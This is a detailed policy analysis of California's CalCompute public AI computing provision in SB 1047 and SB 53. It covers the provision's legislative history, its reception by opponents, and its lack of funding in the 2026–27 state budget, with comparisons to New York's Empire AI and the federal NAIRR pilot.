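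Legislators did the same in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid burdening smaller companies, and later amendments raised it to $500 million. The sponsors thus used CalCompute in press releases to answer critics, but they met the objection itself by exempting small firms from the rules.

The wish to keep CalCompute alive after the veto explains a good deal about SB 53, though it cannot explain the earlier bills, SB 294 and SB 1047. In January 2025, the month SB 53 dates from, Foster wrote that lawmakers "can't let CalCompute die on the vine". The new bill carried over the two parts of SB 1047 that had attracted the least hostility. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had similarly proposed after the veto that SB 1047 be broken into smaller pieces, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprinted. Whistleblower protection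 was one of his examples.

In 2025, Wiener added the safety rules to the bill about CalCompute and whistleblowers only after it had passed the Senate, although the public computer is usually seen as an addition to the safety bill. He may have planned this from January, but that is a guess, since no participant has said so publicly. He knew the technique of introducing a modest text and filling it in later, because his office had described it to reporters in 2023 when explaining the purpose of an intent bill.

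The dates suggest that Wiener's office put the two ideas in one framework in 2023 because it regarded both as part of a state policy on AI. Groups with different priorities then backed the framework, and each had a reason to keep supporting it. The arguments about innovation were already part of the package and became more prominent as opposition grew. After the veto, CalCompute was probably brought back first because it was one of the pieces that could still pass.

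### What opponents made of it

If CalCompute was meant to soften opposition to the safety rules, the Chamber of Progress was the most promising target. The trade association explicitly made the entrenchment argument, and the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that the group, "writing in opposition to the bill, commends the inclusion of CalCompute". The Chamber still opposed SB 1047, and it opposed SB 53 in 2025. Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo also opposed SB 1047 while supporting CalCompute.

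Other business groups ignored CalCompute. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), an analysis on a California Chamber of Commerce website, predicted that SB 1047 would cause substantial parts of the state's AI industry to close or move away. Its pages on the bill's effects on startups do not mention CalCompute. That makes the analysis one-sided, though an economist could reasonably have put a low value on a computer that the state had neither designed nor funded. After the veto, the chamber's president said that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024), the charge that CalCompute was meant to rebut. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill for much the same reason.

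Calvin thought the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was perhaps the loudest opponent. The firm's guide to the bill, a16z's *SB 1047*, stressed that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models, that they would have to certify a model before training it, and that their fees and fines would pay for a new regulator. Free computing time addresses none of these objections, so it would not reassure an investor who fears that a lawsuit could ruin a portfolio company. Some venture capitalists did like the combination of public computing and safety rules. Roy Bahat, who heads the venture fund Bloomberg Beta, had welcomed SB 294 with a toast to "more public dollars for research along with appropriate limits on AI".

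Supporters of open models also objected to liability. Wiener offered them an advisory council to represent open-source development, which was closer to their concern than CalCompute, but neither won them over. They feared losing large open models, which startups and academics could have replaced only with enough public computing to train a frontier model themselves.

Academics disagreed about SB 1047, but apparently not about public computing. In August 2024, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill and that Fei-Fei Li opposed it. In statements published by Wiener's office, Bengio and Hinton praised the testing and enforcement rules. The Washington Post article had quoted Li on how far the public sector had fallen behind, so the Senate Judiciary Committee had in effect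 used her words to argue for CalCompute. The National Research Cloud proposal that inspired CalCompute also came from the Stanford institute she co-directs. The offer of public computing should have appealed to her more than to any other prominent critic, but she still opposed the bill.

Governor Newsom gave no sign that CalCompute, the public computing cluster, influenced him. The Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) opens with a summary of the bill that omits the cluster. Newsom later signed SB 53, which included CalCompute, but by then Wiener had rewritten the safety rules along the lines of the governor's expert report, which is enough to explain the change.

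SB 53 also comes close to a natural experiment, because the plan for CalCompute stayed nearly constant while the rest of the bill changed:

| Stage of SB 53 | Safety duties on developers | Opposition that the committees recorded |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Whistleblower rules only | None |
| July 2025 | Published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower rules | Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed; California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed unless amended |
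| September 2025 | The same in narrower form | The same groups, while Anthropic supported the bill |

Opposition to the bill began once it included safety duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later listed thirteen ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill in response, including dropping outside audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. None of the thirteen concerned CalCompute. The industry groups bargained over the safety rules, but they neither opposed CalCompute nor accepted it in exchange for the rules.

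The comparison is limited because a committee's list includes only letters that arrived on time, and lobbyists who were silent in April may have been waiting for the real bill. The San Francisco Public Press also found strong objections to early drafts of the whistleblower rules, so those rules were not as harmless as the first row suggests. Even so, no opponent of either bill is on record as changing sides because of the public computer.

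The pairing seems to have done more to attract allies. Economic Security California Action might not have sponsored a bill that dealt only with catastrophic risk, and it had standing with progressive and labor groups that the AI safety organizations lacked. Evan Conrad, whose San Francisco Compute Company sells time on GPU clusters, cited the support for academic research and startups when he endorsed SB 1047. The head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropy that also funds work on open digital systems, praised SB 53 because it "democratizes AI" and "safeguards the public". It is impossible to say how many votes such endorsements won, but the Senate had passed both bills nearly unanimously, so the pairing cannot have been decisive there.

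### Could a public computer spread dangerous capabilities?

The bill treats large amounts of compute as dangerous in some hands, but it also proposes to give compute to more people. Olle's interviewer raised this obvious tension on the podcast page, likening CalCompute to a public library and then asking whether "more compute" was "really what we want right now".

The worry applies even if no one trains a frontier model. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. Such systems are far smaller than the models the safety rules cover, and they are the kind a university cluster is meant to run. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked small, specialized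 models therefore also applies to CalCompute, though he did not make that connection.

The sponsors' public statements don't directly answer the concern that public computing could help dangerous projects, but their bills and arguments suggest a reply. The state would choose the users and, under the February 2024 draft, consider the harm they might do. Commercial cloud providers had no such duty toward small customers, so a dangerous project might have found it easier to rent machines than to apply for public ones. A cluster devoted to safety research, as Wiener described it in 2023, would also add to the world's defenses as well as its capabilities. Calvin said on 80,000 Hours that if someone can build a dangerous model for $10,000, California law will not stop it from spreading, so the state should concentrate on expensive models. By that reasoning, a small public cluster adds little to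 a danger that exists anyway, as with the toxicity experiment, which did not need CalCompute.

This is a reasonable defense of the 2024 draft, but it is less convincing for the enacted law, which lacks both the instruction to consider harm and the focus on safety research. The claim that CalCompute is too small to produce a dangerous frontier model also conflicts with Wiener's promise to give startups the resources for "large-scale AI systems", since a cluster that small could not provide them. If CalCompute is big enough to keep that promise, screening its users matters a great deal, and the consortium would have to write the screening rules that the statute leaves out.

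### New York kept them apart

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, a month after SB 294, also combined reporting duties for large developers with a federal computing program. New York, however, adopted safety rules without any provision for public computing. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after securing changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

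The RAISE Act became law in New York without a public computing provision, and industry groups fought it much as they had fought Wiener's bills. This is further evidence that CalCompute did little to reduce opposition. It is not a clean test of whether pairing public computing with safety rules helped win supporters, because New York's legislators had less reason to ask for a computing provision. The state had already set up Empire AI, a computing consortium of universities, through its budget in 2024.

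## Who was to pay for CalCompute

Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 funded CalCompute, and both left the cost to a later budget. The first annual budget after SB 53 became law, for the fiscal year that began on 1 July 2026, funded the act's safety provisions but not CalCompute.

### Authorization and appropriation

To start a program, a legislature normally has to authorize it, by passing a law that creates it and sets out its duties, and also appropriate money for it. California's constitution allows money to leave the state treasury only through an appropriation made by law, so a program that has only been authorized has no money to spend.

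Most appropriations come in the annual budget act. The governor proposes a budget in January and revises it in May, based largely on written requests from state departments, called budget change proposals. The Legislature must pass a budget bill by 15 June. The governor can then reduce or strike out individual amounts, but cannot add any. Lawmakers often pass bills over the summer that amend the amounts, along with "trailer bills" that change other laws to match.

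Section 11546.8 of the Government Code, which covers CalCompute, becomes operative only once the Legislature appropriates money for it. California law distinguishes the date a statute takes effect from the date it becomes operative, and section 11546.8 has been in the code since 1 January 2026 without becoming operative. An ordinary law binds the officials it names even without funding. If the Legislature had voted no money to enforce SB 53's safety rules, for example, the attorney general could still have used available staff to sue a developer.

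The section sets no minimum amount, so even a small appropriation for the consortium would bring all of it into force, but a private gift would not. The provision allowing the University of California to receive donations for CalCompute is not in force either, because it is subdivision (j) of the same section, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. A donor could still give the university a supercomputer under its ordinary power to accept gifts, but that would not create the consortium.

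Wiener could have tried to put an appropriation in the bill. Outside the budget, spending from the General Fund (the state's main account) usually needs a two-thirds vote in each house instead of a simple majority. The early version of SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0, so he might have had the votes. But each house also has an appropriations committee that can hold back bills it considers too expensive, and a bill that spends money at once is more likely to be held back than one that leaves the decision to a future budget. Deferring the decision made CalCompute easier to enact but increased the risk that it would go unfunded.

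### What officials expected it to cost

The main official estimate is in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), a fiscal analysis dated 20 August 2025. The Government Operations Agency told the committee that the consortium and its report would cost $2.5 million in total, covering expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage the project, do the research and write the report. The agency expected to rely on contract workers because the deadline was close.

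The committee was not entirely convinced. It put the cost at "possibly in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to low millions", and noted that the agency could not provide a breakdown. The agency had also left out the travel and other expenses of the consortium's unpaid members, which the committee thought might add a few thousand dollars, or tens of thousands at most.

All of this money was for planning. At an illustrative rent of $2 per GPU-hour, $2.5 million would pay for 1.25 million GPU-hours, or about 140 chips running for a year. That is about twice the 68 GPUs that Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had in 2024. Spending $2.5 million on a report is much easier to justify if it prevents mistakes in a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars than if the eventual cluster is small.

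The committee did not estimate the cost of the cluster. It warned only of "unknown but potentially significant" cost pressures on the University of California if the university ran CalCompute. In California fiscal analyses, a cost pressure is spending that a bill does not require but makes harder to refuse later.

A better estimate was hardly possible, because the bill did not specify a size. Suppose that each chip costs $50,000 to install, including its share of the servers, networking and building, and that electricity costs $2,500 per chip per year. These are round figures for illustration:

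| Size of cluster | Cost to build | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | $5 million | $250,000 |
| 10,000 chips | $500 million | $25 million |
| 100,000 chips | $5 billion | $250 million |

The table leaves out the staff the law requires and the replacement chips a cluster needs every few years to stay useful for AI research. A one-time appropriation or gift could therefore pay for a cluster that the university could not afford to keep running.

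### Fees, donations and a surcharge

SB 1047 never needed an appropriation, because Newsom vetoed it. An early version would have created a Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology to oversee developers, and let the division charge them fees, including one for submitting a safety certification. The fees could not exceed the reasonable cost of administering the section that created the division. CalCompute was in a separate section, with its own clause requiring an appropriation, so the fees could not have paid for it.

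A broader fee would have met a constitutional obstacle. Under Proposition 26, which voters approved in 2010, most state charges count as taxes unless they fit an exception, and a new tax needs a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature. Exceptions include charges that cover the reasonable cost of regulating the payer or providing the payer with a service. A fee to cover the cost of reviewing Google's safety certification would fit the exception for regulation, but a fee to buy chips for university researchers probably would not, since Google would be paying for a benefit that went to other people.

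SB 53 dropped the fees and mentioned only donations. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations thought private gifts might offset the state's costs "to some extent", but did not name a donor or an amount. The bill offered no matching money, and donors would have had to commit before anyone had decided the cluster's size, location or users.

The first proposal with an identifiable payer is the surcharge on verification fees that the Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026. It would make AI companies contribute to a public alternative to the computing power that some of them sell, but the income might be small. If developers paid $20 million a year in verification fees, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $2 million, less than the estimated cost of the planning report. Electricity alone for a 10,000-chip cluster would cost more than twelve times that income. Proposition 26 could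 also be an obstacle, although the agency could argue that developers benefit from a place where independent researchers test their models.

### What the 2026–27 budget did

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, his office listed the CalCompute consortium among the law's achievements. His administration then had the chance to request the $2.5 million that its own agency had estimated.

The budget papers contain other requests related to AI, including one in the State of California's budget summary for $400,000 a year to build relationships with businesses in AI, quantum technology and cloud computing. In April, Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026) listed the Government Operations Agency's requests for $4 million a year for a program to improve college teaching, four positions for a council on career education, and about $3.6 million for a new civil rights office. The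 agenda also included a long briefing on the state's AI pilot projects and procurement rules, and a request from the Department of Technology to carry out its part of SB 53, but no request for CalCompute.

Legislators could have added the money themselves, as they did for many local projects. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on 28 May, lists five items under the Government Operations Agency and seven under the Department of Technology, none of them for CalCompute.

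Legislative leaders and the governor announced a final agreement on 26 June. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), published the next day, itemizes the agency's funding without mentioning CalCompute. It does include money for three other parts of SB 53, which makes the omission hard to explain as an oversight about the act as a whole:

| Part of SB 53 | Estimate in August 2025 | 2026–27 budget |
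|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice: enforcement | $2 million a year, eight positions | $2.2 million, eight positions |
| Office of Emergency Services: incident reports and risk summaries | None (the bill then gave incident reports to the attorney general) | $618,000, two positions |
| Department of Technology: advice on updating the law's scope | None (the bill then let the attorney general update a key definition) | One manager, plus $360,000 for temporary help |
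| CalCompute consortium and report | $2.5 million | No item |

The three funded parts come to about $3.2 million in the first year, not counting the technology manager's salary. The Department of Justice had told the Legislature in 2025 that it could carry out the bill only with additional money, and it received slightly more than it had estimated it would need.

The Legislature amended the budget act through AB 113, which passed both houses on 1 September. One amended item provides $17 million for the Government Operations Agency, and the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026) assigns all of it to purposes other than CalCompute, including $6 million for community organizations in the Inland Empire, east of Los Angeles. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Agenda* (2026) for 31 August summarizes AB 113 in 206 numbered points, none of which mentions CalCompute.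 The agenda's summaries of the trailer bills for state government (AB 184) and higher education (AB 167) do not mention it either.

The summary of AB 113 may omit items, since it ends with "a variety of other one-time investments". The Legislative Analyst's Office's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026) has no CalCompute entry under either the agency or the university, but it also omits the enforcement money for SB 53, so the missing entry is weak evidence that CalCompute received no funding. The main budget act, AB 109, is nearly 275,000 words long, according to GovBuddy's *AB 109* (2026), and the Legislature amended it within the same month through SB 111, according to CalMatters' *SB 111* (2026).

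These bills are still very unlikely to contain money for CalCompute. Budget staff in both houses would have had to miss the item, and StateScoop reported that the state had left the project out. And in November, the agency that would have received the money was recommending a new way to raise it.

A shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation. The final agreement provided for $351.7 billion in spending, and $2.5 million would have been about $7 of every million dollars. The Assembly Budget Committee lists $2.5 million for a honeybee health program. AB 113 also provided $30 million for research on quantum technologies and deep space, so legislators were willing to pay for advanced technology.

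The likely cost of the cluster may have mattered more than the cost of the report. The state was still forecasting an operating deficit of $8.4 billion for 2029–30 and had spent months arguing over cuts to health care. A report recommending a cluster would have led to a request for far more than $2.5 million. That would explain why a cautious finance department preferred not to start the process, though no official has publicly given this reason.

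### The missing consortium and the volunteers' report

Officials had not filled any of the consortium's seats by the start of December 2026, so the report due on 1 January 2027 will be late. Even if the Legislature approved the money in its first week back in January, the consortium would need months to produce the report. Legislators would be wise to set a new deadline in the same bill.

To produce their unofficial report, the volunteers of the 2026 CalCompute Consortium asked donors for a total of $13,700, about half of one percent of the agency's $2.5 million estimate. They need less money partly because they are not paying for staff. Much of the official report would also draw on public information that volunteers can compile cheaply, such as which universities already have clusters and what chips cost. They are less likely to learn what a cloud company would offer the state in a confidential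 bid, or to get the University of California to commit to hosting the machines. If their report is good, the Legislature could use it to decide whether the official version is still worth paying for.

### New York's Empire AI

In New York, by contrast, Governor Kathy Hochul had most of the money and the founding members lined up when she announced Empire AI, a shared computing center for the state's universities. She proposed it in January 2024, a month before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and the Legislature approved the state's share in the budget that spring.

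The original plan was for more than $400 million. New York State would provide up to $275 million, which is 110 times the estimate for California's report. The founding institutions and private donors would provide at least $125 million. The founders were Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the state's two public university systems (SUNY and CUNY) and the Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics and science. Tom Secunda, who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, was another donor.

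The University at Buffalo, part of SUNY, hosts the machines. Researchers began using the first system, Alpha, in the fall of 2024, about six months after the budget passed. Alpha had around a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, which was modest by industry standards. The 2025 state budget added $90 million, which took the planned total above $500 million. The consortium planned a second system, Beta, with nearly 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It also admitted the University of Rochester, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the medical school at Mount Sinai.

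Empire AI had machines running within a year of its announcement, while CalCompute had no consortium more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53. California's budget counts against the simple conclusion that a spending program does not belong in a regulatory bill, because it funded the offices that enforce SB 53's safety rules. Those offices were in a stronger position than CalCompute because the safety rules applied whether or not the Legislature paid for enforcement. Leaving them unfunded would have meant a public failure to enforce the law, whereas the state could leave CalCompute unfunded without breaking any law or embarrassing a department.

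New York also had a sponsor with more control over money. The governor writes the state's budget proposal, and Hochul made Empire AI one of her priorities. Wiener was a legislator whose bill went through the policy committees, and he depended on the governor's administration or budget negotiators to fund it later. New York's universities also had a direct stake, since they were contributing to a machine that their own researchers would use. CalCompute's future users were startups and academics in general, and none of them had been promised computing time that they would lose if the project went unfunded.

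Empire AI serves researchers at its member institutions, so a startup without a university partner gains little from it. California's sponsors wanted to reach companies that could not afford commercial prices. Such companies are harder to organize and less able to contribute money. A CalCompute modeled on Empire AI might have been easier to fund, but it would have done less for the small firms that the entrenchment argument is about.

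Two states are too few to separate these causes. New York had wealthy donors ready, and California might have rejected a separate CalCompute bill too. Still, the comparison suggests that combining the proposals hurt CalCompute less than making it wait for an appropriation that nobody had agreed to provide. Wiener could have kept the proposals together and secured a budget request, a host university or a donor before the bill passed. SB 53's safety duties applied throughout 2026, but CalCompute supplied no GPU-hours that year.

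## The National AI Research Resource and its money

The federal government already runs a program of the kind California has only planned. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States time on AI computers, along with datasets, models and training. NAIRR has no machine of its own. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, matches applicants with supercomputers that federal agencies had already paid for and with services that companies donate. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and has since supported more than 800 research projects. Its yearly budget line would cover about a quarter of the cost of renting chips for one training run of 10^26 operations.

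### A task force and a price

NAIRR and CalCompute both descend from Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud. Congress took up the idea in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense act. Like SB 53, the act ordered only a plan. It required NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to appoint a task force to study whether a national resource was feasible and draw up a roadmap for it. The task force's twelve members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organizations, and included Fei-Fei Li, who later opposed SB 1047. Unlike California's consortium, the task force met, starting work in June 2021 and publishing its plan in January 2023.

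The price usually attached to the plan, $2.6 billion over six years, is the task force's own estimate, and the components add up to it. Agencies would spend $2.25 billion on computing and data resources, in three rounds of $750 million two years apart. An organization to run the program would cost $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million a year. Taking the middle of that range, in millions of dollars:

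3 × 750 + 6 × 60 + 6 × 5 = 2,640

That is an average of $440 million a year, with about 85 percent going to machines and data. Congress never funded the plan at close to that level.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden started NAIRR without waiting for Congress, through Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4 of the order, on safety, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. It made companies report any model they were training or planning to train with more than 10^26 operations, including who held the weights, how they protected them and what tests for dangerous abilities had found. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report their location and computing power.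 Three months later, SB 1047 used the same 10^26 and 10^20 figures.

Section 5 of the order, on innovation and competition, gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot of NAIRR, and NSF launched it in 86. The section also directed agencies to watch for concentrated control of the key inputs to AI, a concern similar to the complaint CalCompute's sponsors made about cloud companies. But the order did not connect the pilot to its reporting requirements. Companies did not receive computing time for reporting a training run, and the order did not require NSF to use the pilot to check their reports.

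Unlike the California bills, the order needed no votes, so Biden's staff had no legislators to win over with a computing program. They still put one in the same document as the reporting duties. That fits the view that people who favored public action on AI tended to want both. It is weak evidence, though, because the order was very long and also covered immigration, civil rights, copyright and much else, so almost any two AI policies of 2023 could have ended up in it together.

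President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duties ended with it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it. The pilot continued without the order because NSF's founding statute already allows it to support computing for research. The government's AI Safety Institute also survived, but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and given more emphasis on national security.

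The new administration also supported NAIRR. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a "lean and sustainable" organization to run the program. The budget request for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, would have cut NSF's budget from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion, but NSF still planned to continue the pilot as a "proof of concept for a potential fully operational NAIRR".

The federal government kept the public computing but lost the safety duties that had been paired with it, while California has SB 53's safety duties but no public computing. In both places, the part that lasted was the one that needed no further decision to continue.

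### Who gets computing time

The pilot has four branches. The main one is NAIRR Open, which NSF leads to serve open research, according to the University of Arizona's *NAIRR Pilot Meeting 2025* (2025). NAIRR Secure handles work on sensitive data such as medical records, NAIRR Software tries to make tools work across different systems, and NAIRR Classroom supplies courses.

The lead applicant must be a researcher or educator based at a US institution. Universities, nonprofits, federal laboratories and state, local or tribal agencies all qualify. Startups and other small businesses qualify only if they hold a federal grant, so a startup with venture capital but no federal grant is ineligible. For most small businesses, that means a grant from the Small Business Innovation Research program, under which large agencies set aside 3.2 percent of the research money they spend outside government for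 small firms. This route became less dependable when Congress let the program's legal authority expire in the fall of 2025. It was still expired in January 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

A startup that does qualify may not want to use NAIRR Open, which is meant for research that others can read and build on. That is a problem for a company whose value depends on keeping its work private. The AI Action Plan suggested a different remedy for startups: a better financial market for compute, so that small buyers would not have to sign long contracts with big cloud companies. Private firms would sell the compute, and no public computer would be needed.

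Applying takes much less work than applying for a research grant. The applicant writes a few pages on the project, the resources it needs and whether the team is ready to use them. Reviewers mostly check that the project fits the program and is feasible on the machine requested, then match it with a provider. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a guide from a company that sells grant-writing software, describes a monthly cycle that is "not a grant competition". Larger allocations usually last a year. Teachers can also request resources for a course.

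Successful applicants mainly get time on supercomputers at universities and national laboratories, credit with commercial cloud companies, and access to models and software. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* lists Delta, Frontera, Bridges-2, Expanse and Anvil among the supercomputers. As an example of model access, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits at the launch for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Such credits partly help outsiders check closed models, which they couldn't do with free chips alone, but OpenAI chose the amount and could decide not to renew it.

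A NAIRR allocation provides computing time but doesn't cover salaries. This matters more since NSF began terminating grants in large numbers in April 2025, including grants for research on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. A team that loses its grant can still apply for GPU-hours, but it may not have the money to pay anyone to use them.

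### How many people use it, and for what

NSF's most recent count, published with the operations center's launch in September 2026, is over 800 research projects and "thousands of innovators and students". Its program page gives an older but more exact count of more than 600 projects and 6,000 students. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the total at about 900 research teams and educators. This number may be higher than 800 just because it includes people who used NAIRR for teaching.

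Use is growing quickly. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), its call for bids to run the program, counted just over 400 teams and educators in the first 18 months, or about 22 a month. The total rose from 400 to 900 in the following year, or about 42 a month. These totals are a poor measure of computing power used, because a course in which students share a few chips counts as much as a team that trains a model for weeks.

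NSF's totals do not show what share went to AI safety research. The first call for proposals, in early 2024, asked for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how to test models, make them harder to attack and check that they respect safety limits. One of the program's four goals is still to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust". Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model.

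Most of the examples NSF now gives are of scientific research that uses AI. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*, an NSF spokesperson said that users were studying the accuracy and robustness of models, as well as diagnostic tools for Alzheimer's disease and cervical cancer. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features a model that identifies insects, weeds and plant diseases on farms, which its developers trained on more than 134 million image pairs. These examples aren't a fair sample, because an agency defending its budget has good reason to emphasize farming and medicine. Still, safety research is unlikely to make up most of the 800 projects.

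### What the operations center buys

On 1 September 2026 NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center, part of the University of California, San Diego, would set up and run a NAIRR Operations Center. Its partner is the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. The award is worth $35 million over five years. Michael Norman of the San Diego center and Dan Stanzione of the Texas center both sat on the 2020 act's task force.

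The center will build a single national portal, coordinate the agencies, companies and universities that supply resources, and provide documentation, training and user support. It will also convene a forum of users and gradually take over the jobs that separate teams have done for the pilot. This is useful because NAIRR's resources are spread over many systems, each with its own accounts, queues and software. A biologist who has never used a supercomputer can lose weeks to learning them and working around incompatibilities. Frank Würthwein, who directs the center, told Bruch that the aim was to make advanced AI resources "genuinely usable".

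NSF's call for bids barred the center from spending the money on hardware to run users' projects, except for minor supporting equipment. It also barred the center from doing its own research and from running competitions to select and fund new resources. If demand keeps doubling, the center can make it easier to apply for computing time but can't add machines to meet that demand.

Seven million dollars a year is small even for coordination. It is about an eighth of the $55 million to $65 million that the task force thought an operating organization would need. A smaller office makes sense because NAIRR is now much smaller than the program the task force planned, which included $2.25 billion of equipment.

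The award gives NAIRR an institutional home beyond January 2026, when the pilot was due to end. But continued funding depends on NSF's priorities, the center's performance and "availability of funds", and no statute requires NSF to keep NAIRR going, so press coverage that called the result permanent overstated it. NSF will review the work after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

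The choice of San Diego gives a University of California campus federal money to learn how to share AI computing among hundreds of outside users. The university is CalCompute's preferred host, and sharing computing in this way is much of what CalCompute's staff would have to do.

### New money, old money and donations

In July 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $25 million for the NAIRR pilot in fiscal 2026, and its Senate counterpart proposed $30 million. The Council of Graduate Schools reported these figures in its *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) and *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The final agreement, which both houses passed in January 2026, adopted the Senate's figure of $30 million, according to Federal Budget IQ and the University of Colorado's *Overview of the Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development* (2026).

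Congress directed NSF to take the pilot's $30 million from its total budget of $8.75 billion, which was $310 million less than the year before. This direction appears in an explanatory statement rather than in the act itself, but section 4 of the act gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a report from House and Senate negotiators (Congressional Record, 2026). In practice, NSF would be very unlikely to ignore it. The same law provided up to $10 million for CAISI, the federal government's main office for testing frontier models, which is a third of the amount set aside for NAIRR.

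NSF spends much more on AI as a whole. The Association of American Universities' leaflet *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) put the total at $700 million a year for supporting AI researchers and building research infrastructure, and named the NAIRR pilot as one of the major initiatives. The $30 million is about 4 percent of that total and about a fifteenth of the yearly average in the task force's plan.

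Much of the computing NAIRR hands out isn't in any NAIRR budget, because agencies had already bought it for other purposes. NSF funded Delta, Frontera and the other university machines before the pilot existed, and was already sharing them among scientists. When a NAIRR project gets a thousand GPU-hours on Delta, an astronomer or a chemist may have to do without them. NSF's call for bids describes the pilot as having "leveraged and expanded" existing investments, so some of the capacity is new, but nobody has published how much. The larger the share that already existed, the more NAIRR is redistributing public computing rather than adding to it.

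Companies supply the rest as in-kind contributions, meaning goods and services in place of cash. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million, most of it computing time on its own cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Together, these two pledges exceed a year of the federal budget line, so NAIRR depends heavily on its corporate partners. Others joined later, and NSF announced a contribution of computing and expert support from one of them, the cloud company Voltage Park. The companies set the dollar values of their contributions themselves, and a $1 million cloud credit costs the seller less than $1 million to honor, particularly if the chips would otherwise have sat idle.

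| Source | Amount | Kind of support | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's direction to NSF, fiscal 2026 | $30 million | Part of NSF's existing budget | The pilot |
| Operations center, from September 2026 | $35 million over five years | NSF award, possibly out of the line above | Coordination, portal, training |
| University and laboratory supercomputers | No separate price | Machines agencies had already funded | Computing time |
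| Nvidia and Microsoft pledges, 2024 | $50 million at the companies' valuation | In kind | Cloud computing and software |
| Task force plan, 2023 | About $440 million a year | Never funded | Machines, data and operations |

NSF funds several related programs whose money is separate from NAIRR's but easily counted with it by mistake. In July 2026 it awarded $83 million for data systems that researchers can use alongside NAIRR, according to the University of Wisconsin's computing center CHTC (2026). In August it announced $100 million for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which will widen local access to computing. NSF also put $75 million into an Allen Institute for AI project to build fully open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million. The operations center will coordinate with the hubs and the data systems.

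### The CREATE AI Act

Members of Congress have tried since 2023 to write NAIRR into law through the CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence). The House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it did not become law before that Congress ended.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the current House bill, H.R. 2385, in March 2025. The Science Committee approved an amended text 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, the latest step listed in LegiScan's *US HB2385*. In the Senate, Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker introduced a companion bill on 29 April 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. Any bill that has not passed both houses by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will have to start again.

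The House bill would create a program office inside NSF, overseen by a steering subcommittee with a White House chair, according to *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, a summary by the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. As introduced, it roughly keeps the pilot's rule for business users, admitting only small firms that have received federal funding. In practice, the bill would stop a future NSF director from quietly ending the program, but Congress would still have to appropriate money for it each year. The $30 million for 2026 came through without any law authorizing NAIRR, so funding seems harder to get than authorization.

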